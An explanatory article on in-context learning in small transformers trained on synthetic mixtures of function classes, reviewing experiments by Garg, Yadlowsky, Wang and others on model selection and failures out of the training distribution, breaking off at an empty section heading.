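# How transformers trained on mixed data fail outside their training distribution

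## In-context learning and what counts as outside the training distribution

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to perform a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of translating French words into English. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model can supply "dog". It is harder to establish whether this ability extends to tasks unlike anything in the training data, and much of the evidence comes from small networks that researchers train on artificial data.

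### Transformers and pretraining

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, turns one sequence of vectors into another. In text, each vector stands for a word or part of a word. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. For each position, it scores how well the vector there matches the vectors up to that point, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of their content to the vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

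Pretraining sets the weights of all these operations. An optimization algorithm compares the network's prediction of each next item with the actual item, across a very large number of sequences, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes two nested loops. The outer loop updates the weights across many documents, and the inner loop adapts within a single document, entirely through the network's internal activity.

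A transformer with frozen weights can learn from examples in its input because attention depends on that input. When the examples change, the same weights can compute a different function of the final item. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) proves by construction that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can carry out a step of gradient descent, a standard fitting method, on examples in its input.

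The French example doesn't show that anything of this kind happens in a language model, because web text is full of French-English word pairs. Garg and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models learn new tasks from the examples or merely pick out one of the many tasks they learned in training, so they built a setting where the two can be told apart.

### A test bed without text

In their setting there are no words at all. The model receives a sequence of numbers, or vectors of numbers, in the form

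x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₙ, f(xₙ), xₙ₊₁

and has to output f(xₙ₊₁). To make one training sequence, a program draws a random function f from some class, draws the inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and computes the outputs. The next sequence gets a new f. Knowing an earlier function is of little use, so the way to a low error is to work out the current function from the examples.

Training minimizes the squared error, averaged over every point in the sequence at which the model makes a prediction. If M is the model, each sequence contributes

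1/(n+1) · Σᵢ [M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁)]²

with i running from 0 to n. The model thus gets practice at predicting from no examples, from one, from two, and so on. Garg and colleagues used a transformer of the GPT-2 type with 12 layers, 8 attention operations side by side in each layer, and 9.5 million weights, which is tiny by the standards of language models. They started from scratch and never showed it text.

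Garg and colleagues' central case is the class of linear functions f(x) = wᵀx in 20 dimensions, where a task is one vector w of 20 weights. They draw both the weights and the inputs from a standard normal distribution, and divide the squared error by 20 so that always answering zero gives an error of 1. On new weight vectors from the same distribution, the trained transformer reached an error of about 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. This is close to, but doesn't match, the best possible method, which reaches exactly zero after 20 examples because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns.

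The model could not have reached its accuracy by storing the weight vectors from training and looking up the nearest one. It was trained on 32 million of them, over 500,000 steps of 64 sequences each. Garg and colleagues calculated how well a lookup could do at best. Using a stored vector w in place of the true vector w′ gives an expected error of ‖w − w′‖²/20. With an ideal choice among 32 million random vectors, this averages 0.216, about 360 times the model's error at 40 examples, because 32 million points are sparse in 20 dimensions. In a second run, they trained the model on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors. An ideal lookup would then have an error of about 0.5, but the model did nearly as well as before.

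This rules out a lookup table, but the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, so it doesn't show that the learned procedure works for every linear function.

The method also worked for more complex classes of functions, with a separate model for each. On decision trees of depth 4, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-learning program. On small neural networks with one hidden layer, the transformer's error was 0.17, the same as that of a network of that form fitted to the examples by gradient descent.

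### Least squares, Lasso and the Bayes-optimal predictor

Judging a transformer's performance requires knowing how well any method could do. For linear functions, the usual benchmark is least squares, which finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outputs. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the convention is to use the shortest.

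Lasso is a variant of least squares for functions in which most weights are zero. It minimizes the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Garg and colleagues trained another model on linear functions with only 3 nonzero weights out of 20. After 10 examples, the model's error was 0.09 and Lasso's was 0.08, both much lower than that of least squares. The architecture was unchanged, so the training data alone made this model behave like Lasso instead of least squares.

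The Bayes-optimal predictor accounts for both cases. It is the predictor with the lowest expected error if test tasks come from the training distribution, and under squared error it equals the average of f(xₙ₊₁) over all functions, each weighted by its probability given the examples. Statisticians call this the posterior mean. For linear functions with noisy outputs y, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, write the prediction as ŵᵀxₙ₊₁, with

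ŵ = ∫ w · p(w) · Πₖ p(yₖ | xₖ, w) dw ⁄ ∫ p(w) · Πₖ p(yₖ | xₖ, w) dw

The product over the examples measures how well w fits them, and p(w) is the probability of w in training. Because p(w) appears in both integrals, a weight vector with zero probability in training contributes nothing to the prediction, no matter how many examples support it.

Suppose, for example, that training contains only lines through the origin with slope 1 or slope 2, equally often, and that outputs carry normally distributed noise with variance 1. At test the true slope is 3, and the first example is x = 1, y = 3. The formula gives slope 2 a probability of about 0.82 and predicts a slope of about 1.82. More examples of the same kind move the prediction towards 2 but never past it. This is the best possible behaviour under the training distribution, even though the prediction never reaches the true slope.

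*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* notes that the posterior mean becomes least squares when the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero and the noise goes to zero. So least squares is optimal in Garg and colleagues' main experiment because of how they drew the weights.

For training data with several function classes, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, give the corresponding formula. Let Mᵢ(P) be the best prediction for prompt P if only class i existed. The best prediction for the mixture is

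β₁M₁(P) + … + βₘMₘ(P), with βᵢ = αᵢpᵢ(P) ⁄ [α₁p₁(P) + … + αₘpₘ(P)]

where αᵢ is the share of class i in the pretraining mixture and pᵢ(P) is the probability density of the prompt under that class. As examples accumulate, the β of the right class normally approaches 1 and the rest fade. This is model selection, though with no separate moment at which the predictor first names the class and then solves the task. Panwar and colleagues checked it on a mixture of two kinds of linear function in ten dimensions, one with a first weight of 3 and the other with a first weight of −3. Their transformer's errors lay almost exactly on those of the formula at every prompt length.

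There is a good theory of what a large enough transformer does inside its training distribution. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarizes the literature the same way: capable transformers track the Bayesian predictor within the trained families and their mixtures, and depart from it outside them. Departing from the Bayesian predictor can give the right answer, as it would have in the toy case above if the model had answered "slope 3".

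### Four ways of leaving the training distribution

"Out of distribution" covers several different situations, and results about one often don't apply to another. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on one-dimensional functions, half of them straight lines and half sinusoids. A simplified version of their setup can illustrate all of these situations. The inputs x come from a standard normal distribution, so nearly all lie between −3 and 3. The lines are y = ax with slopes a between 0 and 2, and the sinusoids are y = sin(bx) with frequencies b that average 1.

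An input shift changes the x values but not the functions. For example, the test function might be the ordinary sinusoid y = sin(x), but with all the examples between x = 8 and x = 10. A milder variant keeps the examples in the training range and moves only the final input outside it.

In a task shift, the inputs resemble those in training and the function belongs to a familiar class, but it comes from a part of that class that training left out. Here, every slope in training was positive, so the line y = −x would be an example. Its steepness is ordinary, and a person who understood lines would have no difficulty with it.

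Functions that belong to no trained class also fall outside the training distribution. An example is y = ½x + ½sin(x), the average of a line and a sinusoid. Yadlowsky and colleagues report that predictions on functions of this sort are erratic. The training data is a mixture only in the sense that some sequences are lines and others are sinusoids, and no sequence adds the two together.

Extreme parameter values are strictly speaking a task shift too, but they raise the separate problem of extrapolation. The function y = sin(6x) has a familiar form but oscillates several times faster than the usual training sinusoid. In one experiment, Yadlowsky and colleagues drew frequencies from a gamma distribution with mean 1, which gives values above 5 a probability of about 2 in 100 million. A run of 32 million sequences would contain fewer than one such value on average. A frequency of 6 is technically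 inside this training distribution, but the model has almost certainly never been trained on it. The definition of "out of distribution" therefore has to include cases with almost zero probability in training, as well as those with exactly zero.

Test data can differ in distribution from the training data without falling outside it. For example, a test that uses only lines with slopes between 0 and 2 has a different distribution from the half-and-half training mixture, but the training data included many lines like each one in the test.

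The boundaries between function classes can also be blurry. Over the usual range of inputs, sin(0.01x) differs from the line 0.01x by less than one part in 5,000, so a model could handle such a slow sinusoid well by treating it as a line. Garg and colleagues found that the model they trained to learn small neural networks could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.05 after 50 examples, although it had never been trained on them specifically. But those networks can represent any linear function exactly by pairing two hidden units with opposite weights, so this hardly counts as success on a new class, even though linear functions had zero probability in training.

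Authors also use the same terms for different things, and papers that seem to disagree on whether transformers generalize have sometimes just tested different shifts. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, use "covariate shift" only for a change in the inputs x, and their "task shift" includes outputs that are not a linear function of x. Goddard and colleagues treat the whole prompt as the input, so they count a change in the weight vectors as a special kind of covariate shift. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out a similar split over "task diversity", which some authors measure by the number of tasks within one class and others by the number of classes.

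### Why the line is hard to draw for a language model

All these distinctions depend on knowing the training distribution. In the test bed, the researcher wrote the program that generates the data, and that program specifies p(w), the input distribution and the share of each class. The researcher can therefore tell whether the program could have generated a given test function during training, and often how likely that was.

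Nobody can tell exactly what lies outside the training distribution of a model trained on a large part of the web. Panwar and colleagues use artificial settings partly because real pretraining data is so large and hard to model theoretically. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) likewise holds that large, heterogeneous datasets obscure the limits of language models' generalization. A model that answers an odd-looking question well may have worked out something new, or its training data may have included an old forum post with much the same question. Lampinen and colleagues discuss cases in which language models perform well even though the answers in the prompt's examples are random. They suggest that in these cases the models often recover a known task and learn nothing new from the prompt. Goddard and colleagues argue that training data cannot cover everything, because there will always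 be tasks no one has encountered before.

The test bed is narrow. Lampinen and colleagues stress that learning a function from input-output pairs is only a small part of what language models do with their context. They also adapt to instructions, explanations and roles assigned in the prompt, none of which is given as a list of pairs (x, f(x)).

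## The 2023 experiment on mixtures of function classes

Garg and colleagues had trained a separate transformer for each function class. In November 2023, Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which they trained a single transformer on a mixture of two classes. Mixing the classes barely reduced accuracy on functions from either one, but the researchers found little sign that the model generalized to functions from other classes.

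### The design

The network has the same size and shape as the one Garg and colleagues used, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It was trained for a million steps of 1,024 sequences each, or about a billion sequences in total, 32 times as many as in the earlier work.

Yadlowsky and colleagues generated functions from four classes:

- Dense linear functions, f(x) = βᵀx/√20, where all 20 weights in β come from a standard normal distribution.
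- Sparse linear functions, f(x) = βᵀx/√s, where only s of the 20 weights differ from zero. In training, s was 2.
- ReLU networks, which are small neural networks with random weights and one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.
- Sinusoids of a single variable, f(x) = β·cos(2πωx), with a random height β and a random frequency ω.

The divisors in these formulas keep the outputs of the different classes at a comparable size. Otherwise, the class with the largest outputs would account for most of the squared error. The main results use noiseless outputs, but the team found similar results with noise added.

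These sinusoids differ a little from the simplified ones in the previous section. A frequency of 1 means one full wave per unit of x, so the curve goes through about six waves between −3 and 3. Every function in the class is a cosine, so each has a peak or trough at x = 0.

A pretraining mixture has the form w·A + (1−w)·B. For each sequence, the program picks class A with probability w and class B otherwise, then draws a function from that class. With w = 0.25, for example, a quarter of the sequences might come from dense linear functions and three quarters from sparse ones. The value of w stays fixed throughout a training run.

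### Choosing between trained classes costs almost nothing

The main test used a half-and-half mixture of dense and sparse linear functions, with 16 examples in the prompt. The two classes need quite different methods at that length. If the function is dense, 16 equations leave 4 of the 20 dimensions undetermined, so even the best predictor has an average error of 4/20, or 0.2, on a scale where always answering zero gives 1. If the function is sparse, 16 examples are more than enough, because there are only 190 ways to choose 2 positions out of 20, and from the third example onwards only the right pair can fit the data exactly. Least squares doesn't use the sparsity, so its average error on a sparse function would still be 0.2.

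A model that does well on both classes therefore has to change its method according to the examples, and the mixture model did. Its error was similar to a dense specialist's on dense functions and a sparse specialist's on sparse functions. This held across prompt lengths and for other values of w, as long as each class made up a nontrivial share of the training data. The small gaps that appeared closed quickly as the number of examples grew.

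Yadlowsky and colleagues tested each model trained on a single function class on the class it had not seen. The model trained only on sparse functions had a high error on dense ones, and vice versa, even though both classes are linear.

Mixtures of dense linear functions and ReLU networks gave much the same results, except that a model trained only on ReLU networks predicted linear functions better as the prompt grew longer. This is probably because ReLU networks can approximate linear functions.

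In theory, selecting the right function class should take only a few examples here. The best mixture prediction weights each class by the probability density of the prompt under it. With noise-free outputs, three examples are enough to identify the class. If some pair of positions fits them exactly, the function is sparse; otherwise, it is dense. The ideal predictor would therefore be uncertain about the class only at the very start of the prompt.

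Yadlowsky and colleagues infer that the mixture model is nearly optimal because it matches the specialists, which Garg and colleagues had shown to be nearly optimal. But Garg and colleagues' sparse specialist was only about level with Lasso, and both still made errors after 10 examples of functions with 3 nonzero weights. A brute-force search through the 1,140 possible sets of three positions would find the exact function from 4 noise-free examples. "Optimal" here therefore means level with a good practical method. The better-supported finding is that a model trained on both classes performs almost as well as one trained on a single class.

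*Transformers Can Optimally Learn Regression Mixture Models* covers a case in which the best method can be written explicitly. The functions come from a finite set of linear functions, like the slopes 1 and 2 in the previous section's example, and the best method weights each candidate exponentially by how well it fits the examples. Transformers reached a low error on such data. Attention does not seem to be necessary for selecting among tasks with little loss of accuracy. According to *Can Mamba In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?*, Mamba, a type of network that carries a running summary of the sequence instead of attending to earlier positions, also matches single-task models and transformers on mixtures.

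The effect of model size depended on the function class. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million weights on half-and-half mixtures of function classes. On dense linear functions, the smallest model did relatively poorly and the other two did about equally well. On sparse functions, the largest was clearly better than the other two. On ReLU networks, size made no difference. The team sees a general trend of model selection improving with size. But a small model could also do badly on sparse functions because it is poor at sparse regression, even when it selects the right class. Testing models of each size trained on a single class would separate the two explanations, but this comparison includes only models trained on mixtures.

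### Rare families and named families

The mixtures so far gave each function class a reasonable share of the training data. Tripuraneni, Doshi and Yadlowsky (2023) also studied classes that are rare in training, in a companion paper for a NeurIPS workshop, *Can Transformers In-Context Learn Task Mixtures?* For balanced mixtures, they again report that having to identify the class from the examples adds almost no error. For rare classes, the error doesn't fall steadily as the prompt includes more examples, and the shape of the curve depends on the task.

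A toy case shows how extra examples can make predictions worse. Suppose that nearly all training functions are lines through the origin, and the test function is the slow cosine y = cos(0.2πx). Before any examples, the sensible prediction at x = 2 is zero, and the true value is about 0.3. The first example is x = 0.5, y = 0.95. A line through the origin and that point has a slope of 1.9, so the prediction at x = 2 jumps to 3.8. Later examples rule out a line, and the error falls again.

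The workshop paper also covers conditional pretraining, in which the model receives an instruction naming the task family. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that such instructions can reduce the overhead of selecting a family from the examples. A balanced mixture has little of this overhead, so instructions should help most when a family is rare or the prompt is short.

In the mixture that Panwar and colleagues used, the first weight is either 3 or −3. Without the family's name and before any examples, the two possibilities cancel, so the best prediction gives the first input no weight. With the name, the prediction can include the right multiple of that input immediately. If the inputs have variance 1, this lowers the expected squared error of the first prediction by 9. A predictor without the name catches up after a few examples, because the examples reveal the family.

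*Provable Benefits of Task-Specific Prompts for In-context Learning* finds a similar split between the roles of prompt and examples in a theoretical analysis of a one-layer attention model. When tasks fall into groups, a prompt tuned to a group accounts for the group's average task, and the examples account for variation around that average.

### Linear functions between sparse and dense

The half-and-half linear mixture contained functions with 2 nonzero weights and functions with 20, but none in between. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested the model across the whole range, again with 16 examples, and its error stayed close to the specialists' throughout.

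They then compared the models' predictions directly. For each number of nonzero weights, they took the mean squared difference between the mixture model's predictions and those of one specialist, and divided it by the mean squared difference between the two specialists' predictions. A value of 0 means the mixture model's predictions are identical to that specialist's, and 1 means they differ from them as much as the other specialist's do. A model that averaged the two specialists' predictions would score ¼ against both.

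At the sparse and dense ends of the range, the mixture model's predictions were almost identical to those of the matching specialist. At around 4 nonzero weights, they differed from both specialists' predictions. Yadlowsky and colleagues describe the mixture model's predictions from about 3 to 7 nonzero weights as in between those of the two specialists.

After 16 noise-free examples from a function with 4 nonzero weights, no function with only 2 nonzero weights fits the data, so the exact Bayesian predictor for this mixture would assign the dense class a probability of 1. The transformer switches from one class to the other gradually, rather than abruptly as this predictor does.

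Blended predictions suggested that transformers might have a general tendency to combine the classes they have learned, which would let them handle functions that training never included. Sparse and dense linear functions are a poor test of this, because a function with 5 nonzero weights is still linear, and least squares would have the same average error on it as on a dense function. Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore used two classes with much less in common.

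### Adding a line to a sinusoid

For this test they used functions of one variable and trained three models: one on lines through the origin, one on sinusoids, and one on a half-and-half mixture. The test functions were convex combinations, of the form

f(x) = c·(line) + (1−c)·(sinusoid), with c between 0 and 1

where the y-values of the two functions add up. To see what a model had made of a set of examples, the team held the examples fixed, swept the final input across a range of x values, and plotted the predictions as a curve.

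The mixture model produced a good line when given examples from a line and a good cosine when given examples from a cosine. The lines-only model also did well on lines, and the sinusoids-only model did well on cosines. None of the three predicted well when given examples from a combination of the two, though the lines-only model at least approximated the line of best fit.

Yadlowsky and colleagues then varied the proportions of the line and the sinusoid. The mixture model's predictions were reasonable when either part made up most of the function, because a function from one trained class was a good approximation. The predictions became erratic when both parts contributed substantially, with shapes that had little basis in the examples.

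This can happen even when the prompt contains enough information to identify the function. A combination has only three unknowns: the slope of the line, the height of the wave and its frequency. A simple program could try many frequencies, solve linear equations for the slope and height at each one, and keep the best fit. This would normally recover the function from a modest number of noise-free points. But no training sequence required this procedure, and the transformer didn't learn it.

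Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that the blending they saw with linear functions is not a general tendency of transformers. Their narrower hypothesis is that a transformer can select the best class and predict with it when the examples are close to a class it was trained on.

The 2023 evidence for this failure consists of plots, but a later experiment measured the errors in a similar one. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer on five classes of wave: multiples of sin(x), cos(x), sin(2x), cos(2x) and sin(3x). They tested it on weighted sums of the first four and averaged the squared error over 128 runs. With 31 to 40 examples in the prompt, the error was about 0.00002 on the single waves and 0.049 on the sums. Random guesses within the range of each sum would have given an error of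 0.156.

The transformer did worst on the sum of all four waves. Its error was 0.184, about half that of random guessing, and had barely improved after the first ten examples. The frequencies in this test are fixed, so only the four multipliers are unknown, and least squares on the four waves would normally find them exactly from four examples.

In a second model, Zhang and colleagues replaced the sin(3x) class with a single kind of sum, sin(x) plus sin(2x), and kept the amount of training data the same. The average error on sums fell from 0.049 to 0.0015. On the sum of all four waves, which was still absent from training, it fell from 0.184 to 0.0007. The error rose slightly only on the sum of sin(x) and cos(x), where it was low in both models. So a transformer of this kind can learn to fit sums of waves, and including one type of sum in the training data was enough for good predictions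 on most of the others.

### Sinusoids of rare frequency

The second failure occurs on extreme members of a class the model was trained on. Unlike the sums, these functions have a small positive probability under the training distribution, which matters for the theory.

The gamma distribution from which Yadlowsky and colleagues drew each frequency ω has shape 6 and scale 1/6. Its density is

p(ω) = 6⁶ · ω⁵ · e^(−6ω) ⁄ 120

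The standard deviation is about 0.41, around the mean of 1. Because the shape is a whole number, the probability of a frequency above some value t has an exact formula:

P(ω > t) = e^(−6t) · [1 + 6t + (6t)²/2! + (6t)³/3! + (6t)⁴/4! + (6t)⁵/5!]

For t = 5, the bracket comes to 241,231 and e^(−30) is about 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Their product is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, or 2.3 in 100 million. The same calculation for other values shows how quickly the training data thins out:

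| Frequency above | Probability | Expected number in 1.024 billion sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 in 100 | 21 million |
| 3 | 3.2 in 10,000 | 330,000 |
| 4 | 3.1 in a million | 3,200 |
| 5 | 2.3 in 100 million | 23 |
| 6 | 1.4 in 10 billion | 0.14 |

These counts apply to a model trained only on sinusoids. In the half-and-half mixture with lines, the expected numbers are half as large.

A frequency below 0.01 has a probability of about 6 in 100 billion, so a run of this length most likely contains none. A wave with such a low frequency is almost flat, changing by less than 2% of its height between x = 0 and x = 3.

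Yadlowsky and colleagues roughly estimate that the probability of a frequency below 0.01 or above 5 is less than 1 in 10 million, and they expect about 100 such functions among a billion. The exact number is about a quarter of that.

The sinusoids-only model and the mixture model both received prompts from sinusoids of increasing frequency, inside and outside the training range. Both predicted well at first, even at frequencies that were uncommon in training, but their predictions got dramatically worse once the frequencies were so rare that they were effectively out of distribution. The good predictions at uncommon frequencies mean that training data doesn't have to cover a class evenly for the model to handle its less common members.

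Fast waves are harder to predict as well as rarer in the training data, so rarity may not be the only cause of the breakdown. At frequency 1, the curve goes from peak to trough as x moves by 0.5. At frequency 5, it does so within 0.1, so the network has to distinguish much closer inputs. Training a model on many sinusoids with frequencies around 5 would show how much of the failure comes from this difficulty alone, but Yadlowsky and colleagues report no such control.

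### What the measurements support

The evidence for successful model selection is stronger than the evidence for the failures. For model selection, Yadlowsky and colleagues measured mean squared errors and plotted them against prompt length for several mixtures. For the combinations and the rare frequencies, they show predicted curves for a few prompts. A curve that misses the function shows that a failure occurs, but a few curves can't show how often it occurs or how large the average error is. The term "erratic" describes how the curves look and is not quantified.

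The team infers from these results that transformers' in-context learning "may be more closely tied to the coverage of their pretraining data mixtures" than to inductive biases that give the models a fundamental ability to generalize. An inductive bias is a tendency of the architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A second workshop paper, *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023), draws the same conclusion with the same "may". The main paper also limits its claim to the regimes studied and refers to "limited evidence" for generalization beyond the training data. Some early readers were less careful, including the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Business Insider.

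We would expect both failures if coverage were decisive, but neither tests the idea directly. A direct test would add functions to the training data and see which failures disappear. Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the proportions of the function classes in the mixture, but never trained a model on combinations of a line and a sinusoid. The second model of Zhang and colleagues comes closer to such a test. Its result is partly encouraging for generalization, because the training data needed to include some kind of sum but not every kind.

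The experiment also leaves open whether language models behave the same way. The small transformers take in and produce numbers, whereas a language model works with tokens, drawn from a fixed list of text pieces, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to build a closer equivalent by dividing the range of values into buckets, using the bucket numbers as tokens, and training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the correct bucket, so it doesn't distinguish a guess in the neighbouring bucket from one far away. After what they describe as 5 million epochs of training, the loss had not fallen significantly, so they could not test whether a tokenized model would show the same success and failures.

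Even a working version would still have had to be extended to natural language. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that it is less clear there what counts as a task family, or what a convex combination of two tasks would mean.

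## What the model computes when no trained function class fits

Yadlowsky and colleagues called their model's predictions for a line plus a sinusoid erratic, but that description doesn't explain what the model was computing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, argue that a transformer in this situation still picks one of its training classes and fits a function from that class to the examples, as it learned to do in training, even if no such function is close to the true one.

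### Fitting the wrong class

Wang and colleagues trained three GPT-2-type transformers, each on one class of functions of 20 inputs: linear functions, ReLU networks, or quadratic functions, where y is a weighted sum of the squared inputs. They then tested every transformer on all three classes.

For comparison, they fitted ordinary models to the examples in the test prompts, using 1,000 steps of gradient descent. When the test function was quadratic, for instance, they fitted a linear model to its examples and compared that model's error with the error of the transformer trained on linear functions.

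Each transformer reached near-zero error on its own class. On the other classes, given enough examples, its error was close to that of the ordinary model from its training class. For example, the transformer trained on linear functions had about the same error on quadratic functions as a fitted linear model.

A linear model can do no better on these quadratic functions than predict zero everywhere. The functions are weighted sums of squares, and the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, so x and −x are equally likely and give the same output. This limit on linear models may also explain why Wang and colleagues saw no improvement on quadratic functions or ReLU networks when they raised the number of distinct weight vectors in the linear training data from 1,000 to a million.

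When the transformers trained on linear or quadratic functions are tested on a different class, their error curves peak at exactly 20 examples, which is the number of dimensions.

Least squares has the same peak, and a one-dimensional case shows why. With a single example, the fitted slope is y/x. Suppose the true function is a line with slope 1 plus a part that no line can represent, which adds 0.5 to y. The fitted slope is 1.25 if the example is at x = 2, but 11 if it is at x = 0.05. With more examples, the line no longer has to pass through every point, so one small x distorts the slope much less.

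In 20 dimensions, least squares runs into trouble at 20 examples, because exactly one weight vector then fits them all. That vector must also fit the part of the target that a linear function can't capture, which often requires very large weights. With fewer examples, least squares chooses the shortest vector that fits. If the part a linear function can't capture behaves like independent noise with variance 1, it adds n/(19 − n) to the expected squared error for n up to 18 examples, and 20/(n − 21) for 22 or more.

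| Examples | Added error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 3.8 |
| 18 | 18 |
| 19 to 21 | infinite |
| 22 | 20 |
| 30 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

These values are only a rough guide to the experiment, because the leftover part of a quadratic function depends on the inputs. A noise-free function from the trained class has no leftover part, so it produces no peak.

The peak is good evidence that the transformers were fitting 20 weights, since there is no obvious reason for another kind of method to fail at that point. The rest of the evidence is weaker, because Wang and colleagues compared average errors, and two methods can have the same average error but make different predictions. A match with a model fitted by gradient descent also doesn't show that the transformer itself performs gradient descent, because any other method that reached the same fit would have the same error.

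Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, show one way that fixed weights could limit a transformer to one function class. They constructed a transformer whose early layers compute the powers 1, x, x² and so on for every input in the prompt, and whose final attention layer approximates the least-squares coefficients. The weights fix which powers are available, so the examples can change only the coefficients. Given many examples of some other function, this transformer would return roughly the best polynomial approximation to it, as long as the inputs still follow the training distribution. Hsu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so their work shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not that training produces it.

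### Several trained classes, none of them right

Wang and colleagues trained a fourth transformer on all three classes together. They tested it on four new ones: weighted sums of square roots, weighted sums of cubes, sums of a linear and a quadratic function, and networks whose hidden units use an S-shaped sigmoid curve instead of ReLU. On each new class, its error was close to that of whichever single-class transformer did best there. (They don't explain how they took square roots of normally distributed inputs, half of which are negative.)

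The sum of a linear and a quadratic function is the closest counterpart to the line plus a sinusoid. The quadratic part accounts for 75% of the average squared output, so the best quadratic function leaves 25% unexplained and the best linear function leaves 75%. Least squares with 40 unknowns, one for each input and one for each squared input, would fit the sum exactly after 40 noise-free examples. The transformer had trained on both parts separately but still did only about as well as the best single-class model.

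Wang and colleagues conclude that the transformer selects the training class that fits best. But in an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) note that, of the models trained on a single class, the one trained on ReLU networks did best on all four tests. The results therefore also fit a simpler rule, that the transformer treats any unfamiliar function as a ReLU network. Testing on a class where the model trained only on linear functions, or the one trained only on quadratic functions, does best would distinguish the two explanations.

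Their account agrees with part of the 2023 experiment, where the lines-only model roughly produced the line of best fit. It fits less well with the erratic curves of the model trained on both lines and sinusoids, since neither a line nor a slow cosine looks erratic. But a fast cosine can pass close to many scattered points, so the best-fitting sinusoid may look nothing like the true function, which could explain the erratic curves. We can't tell from average errors whether this happened.

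### The selection theorem

Wang and colleagues also analyse selection mathematically for a mixture of linear functions. Each component of the training data has a share π, a typical input mean μ and a typical weight vector. To generate a prompt, the program picks a component, then draws an input mean and a weight vector from normal distributions centred on that component's typical values. The inputs vary around the drawn mean, and the outputs include normally distributed noise.

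Ziqian Lin and Kangwook Lee had already derived the best possible predictor for such data. It adjusts each component's typical weight vector to fit the examples, and then averages the adjusted vectors. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of two components in this average, then

q₁ ⁄ q₂ = (π₁ ⁄ π₂) · e^(A + B)

The term A depends only on the inputs:

A = [Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₂‖² − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₁‖²] ⁄ [2(v + (n+1)s²)]

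Here v is the variance of the inputs around their mean, s² is the variance of that mean within a component, and the sums run over all n+1 inputs, including the final one. A is positive when the inputs lie closer to the first component's typical mean, so inputs that resemble a component's training inputs raise that component's share, regardless of the outputs.

The term B depends on how well each component fits. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, B is zero or positive if the average squared error of the first component's typical weights on the examples is no higher than that of the second's. They call this the low-test-error preference. The theorem does not require the examples to come from a linear function.

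If the weights don't vary within a component, B is the difference between the two components' total squared errors, divided by twice the noise variance. Suppose training contained only the functions y = x and y = −x, equally often, with noise of variance 1 and the same inputs for both. The test function is y = 0.5x, and the examples are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The squared errors total 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for y = x and 2.25 + 9 = 11.25 for y = −x. So B = (11.25 − 1.25)/2 = 5, and the odds in favour of y = x are e⁵, or about 148 to 1. The predicted slope is 0.993 · 1 + 0.007 · (−1), or about 0.99.

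After the first example, the odds were only e to 1 and the predicted slope was 0.46, which is almost right. The second example was perfectly accurate but made the prediction much worse, because the predictor shifted more weight to the better of two wrong answers.

If the weights instead vary within each component, with a variance of 1 around +1 and −1, the same two examples give a predicted slope of about 0.48, and further examples bring it closer to 0.5. A slope of 0.5 is then well within the training distribution. Selecting a component hurts the prediction only when no function in that component is close to the true one.

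In the 2024 version of the theorem, Wang and colleagues require the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ to be at least 1 for every example. This is impossible in more than one dimension, because xxᵀ maps any vector perpendicular to x to zero. The theorem doesn't need this condition, because Wang and colleagues also assume that the average of xxᵀ over the examples equals the identity matrix, which is enough to derive the result from Lin and Lee's formula. Long prompts with standard normal inputs approximately satisfy this second condition.

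Without this other condition, the formula can favour the component with the larger squared error. Suppose the two examples are at x = (10, 0) and x = (0, 1), and the noise and the weights within each component have variance 1. The first component's typical weights miss only the first output, by 5, and the second component's miss only the second output, by 1.5. The formula favours the first component by about 1.5 to 1, although its squared error is 25 against 2.25. This is because changing one weight by 0.5 corrects an error of 5 at an input of 10, while correcting an error of 1.5 at an input of 1 takes a change of 1.5.

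Wang and colleagues checked the theorem numerically on examples from a ReLU network and found that components with lower errors received larger shares. These calculations used Lin and Lee's formula directly, so they do not test whether a trained transformer follows it.

### Guarantees for selecting a method

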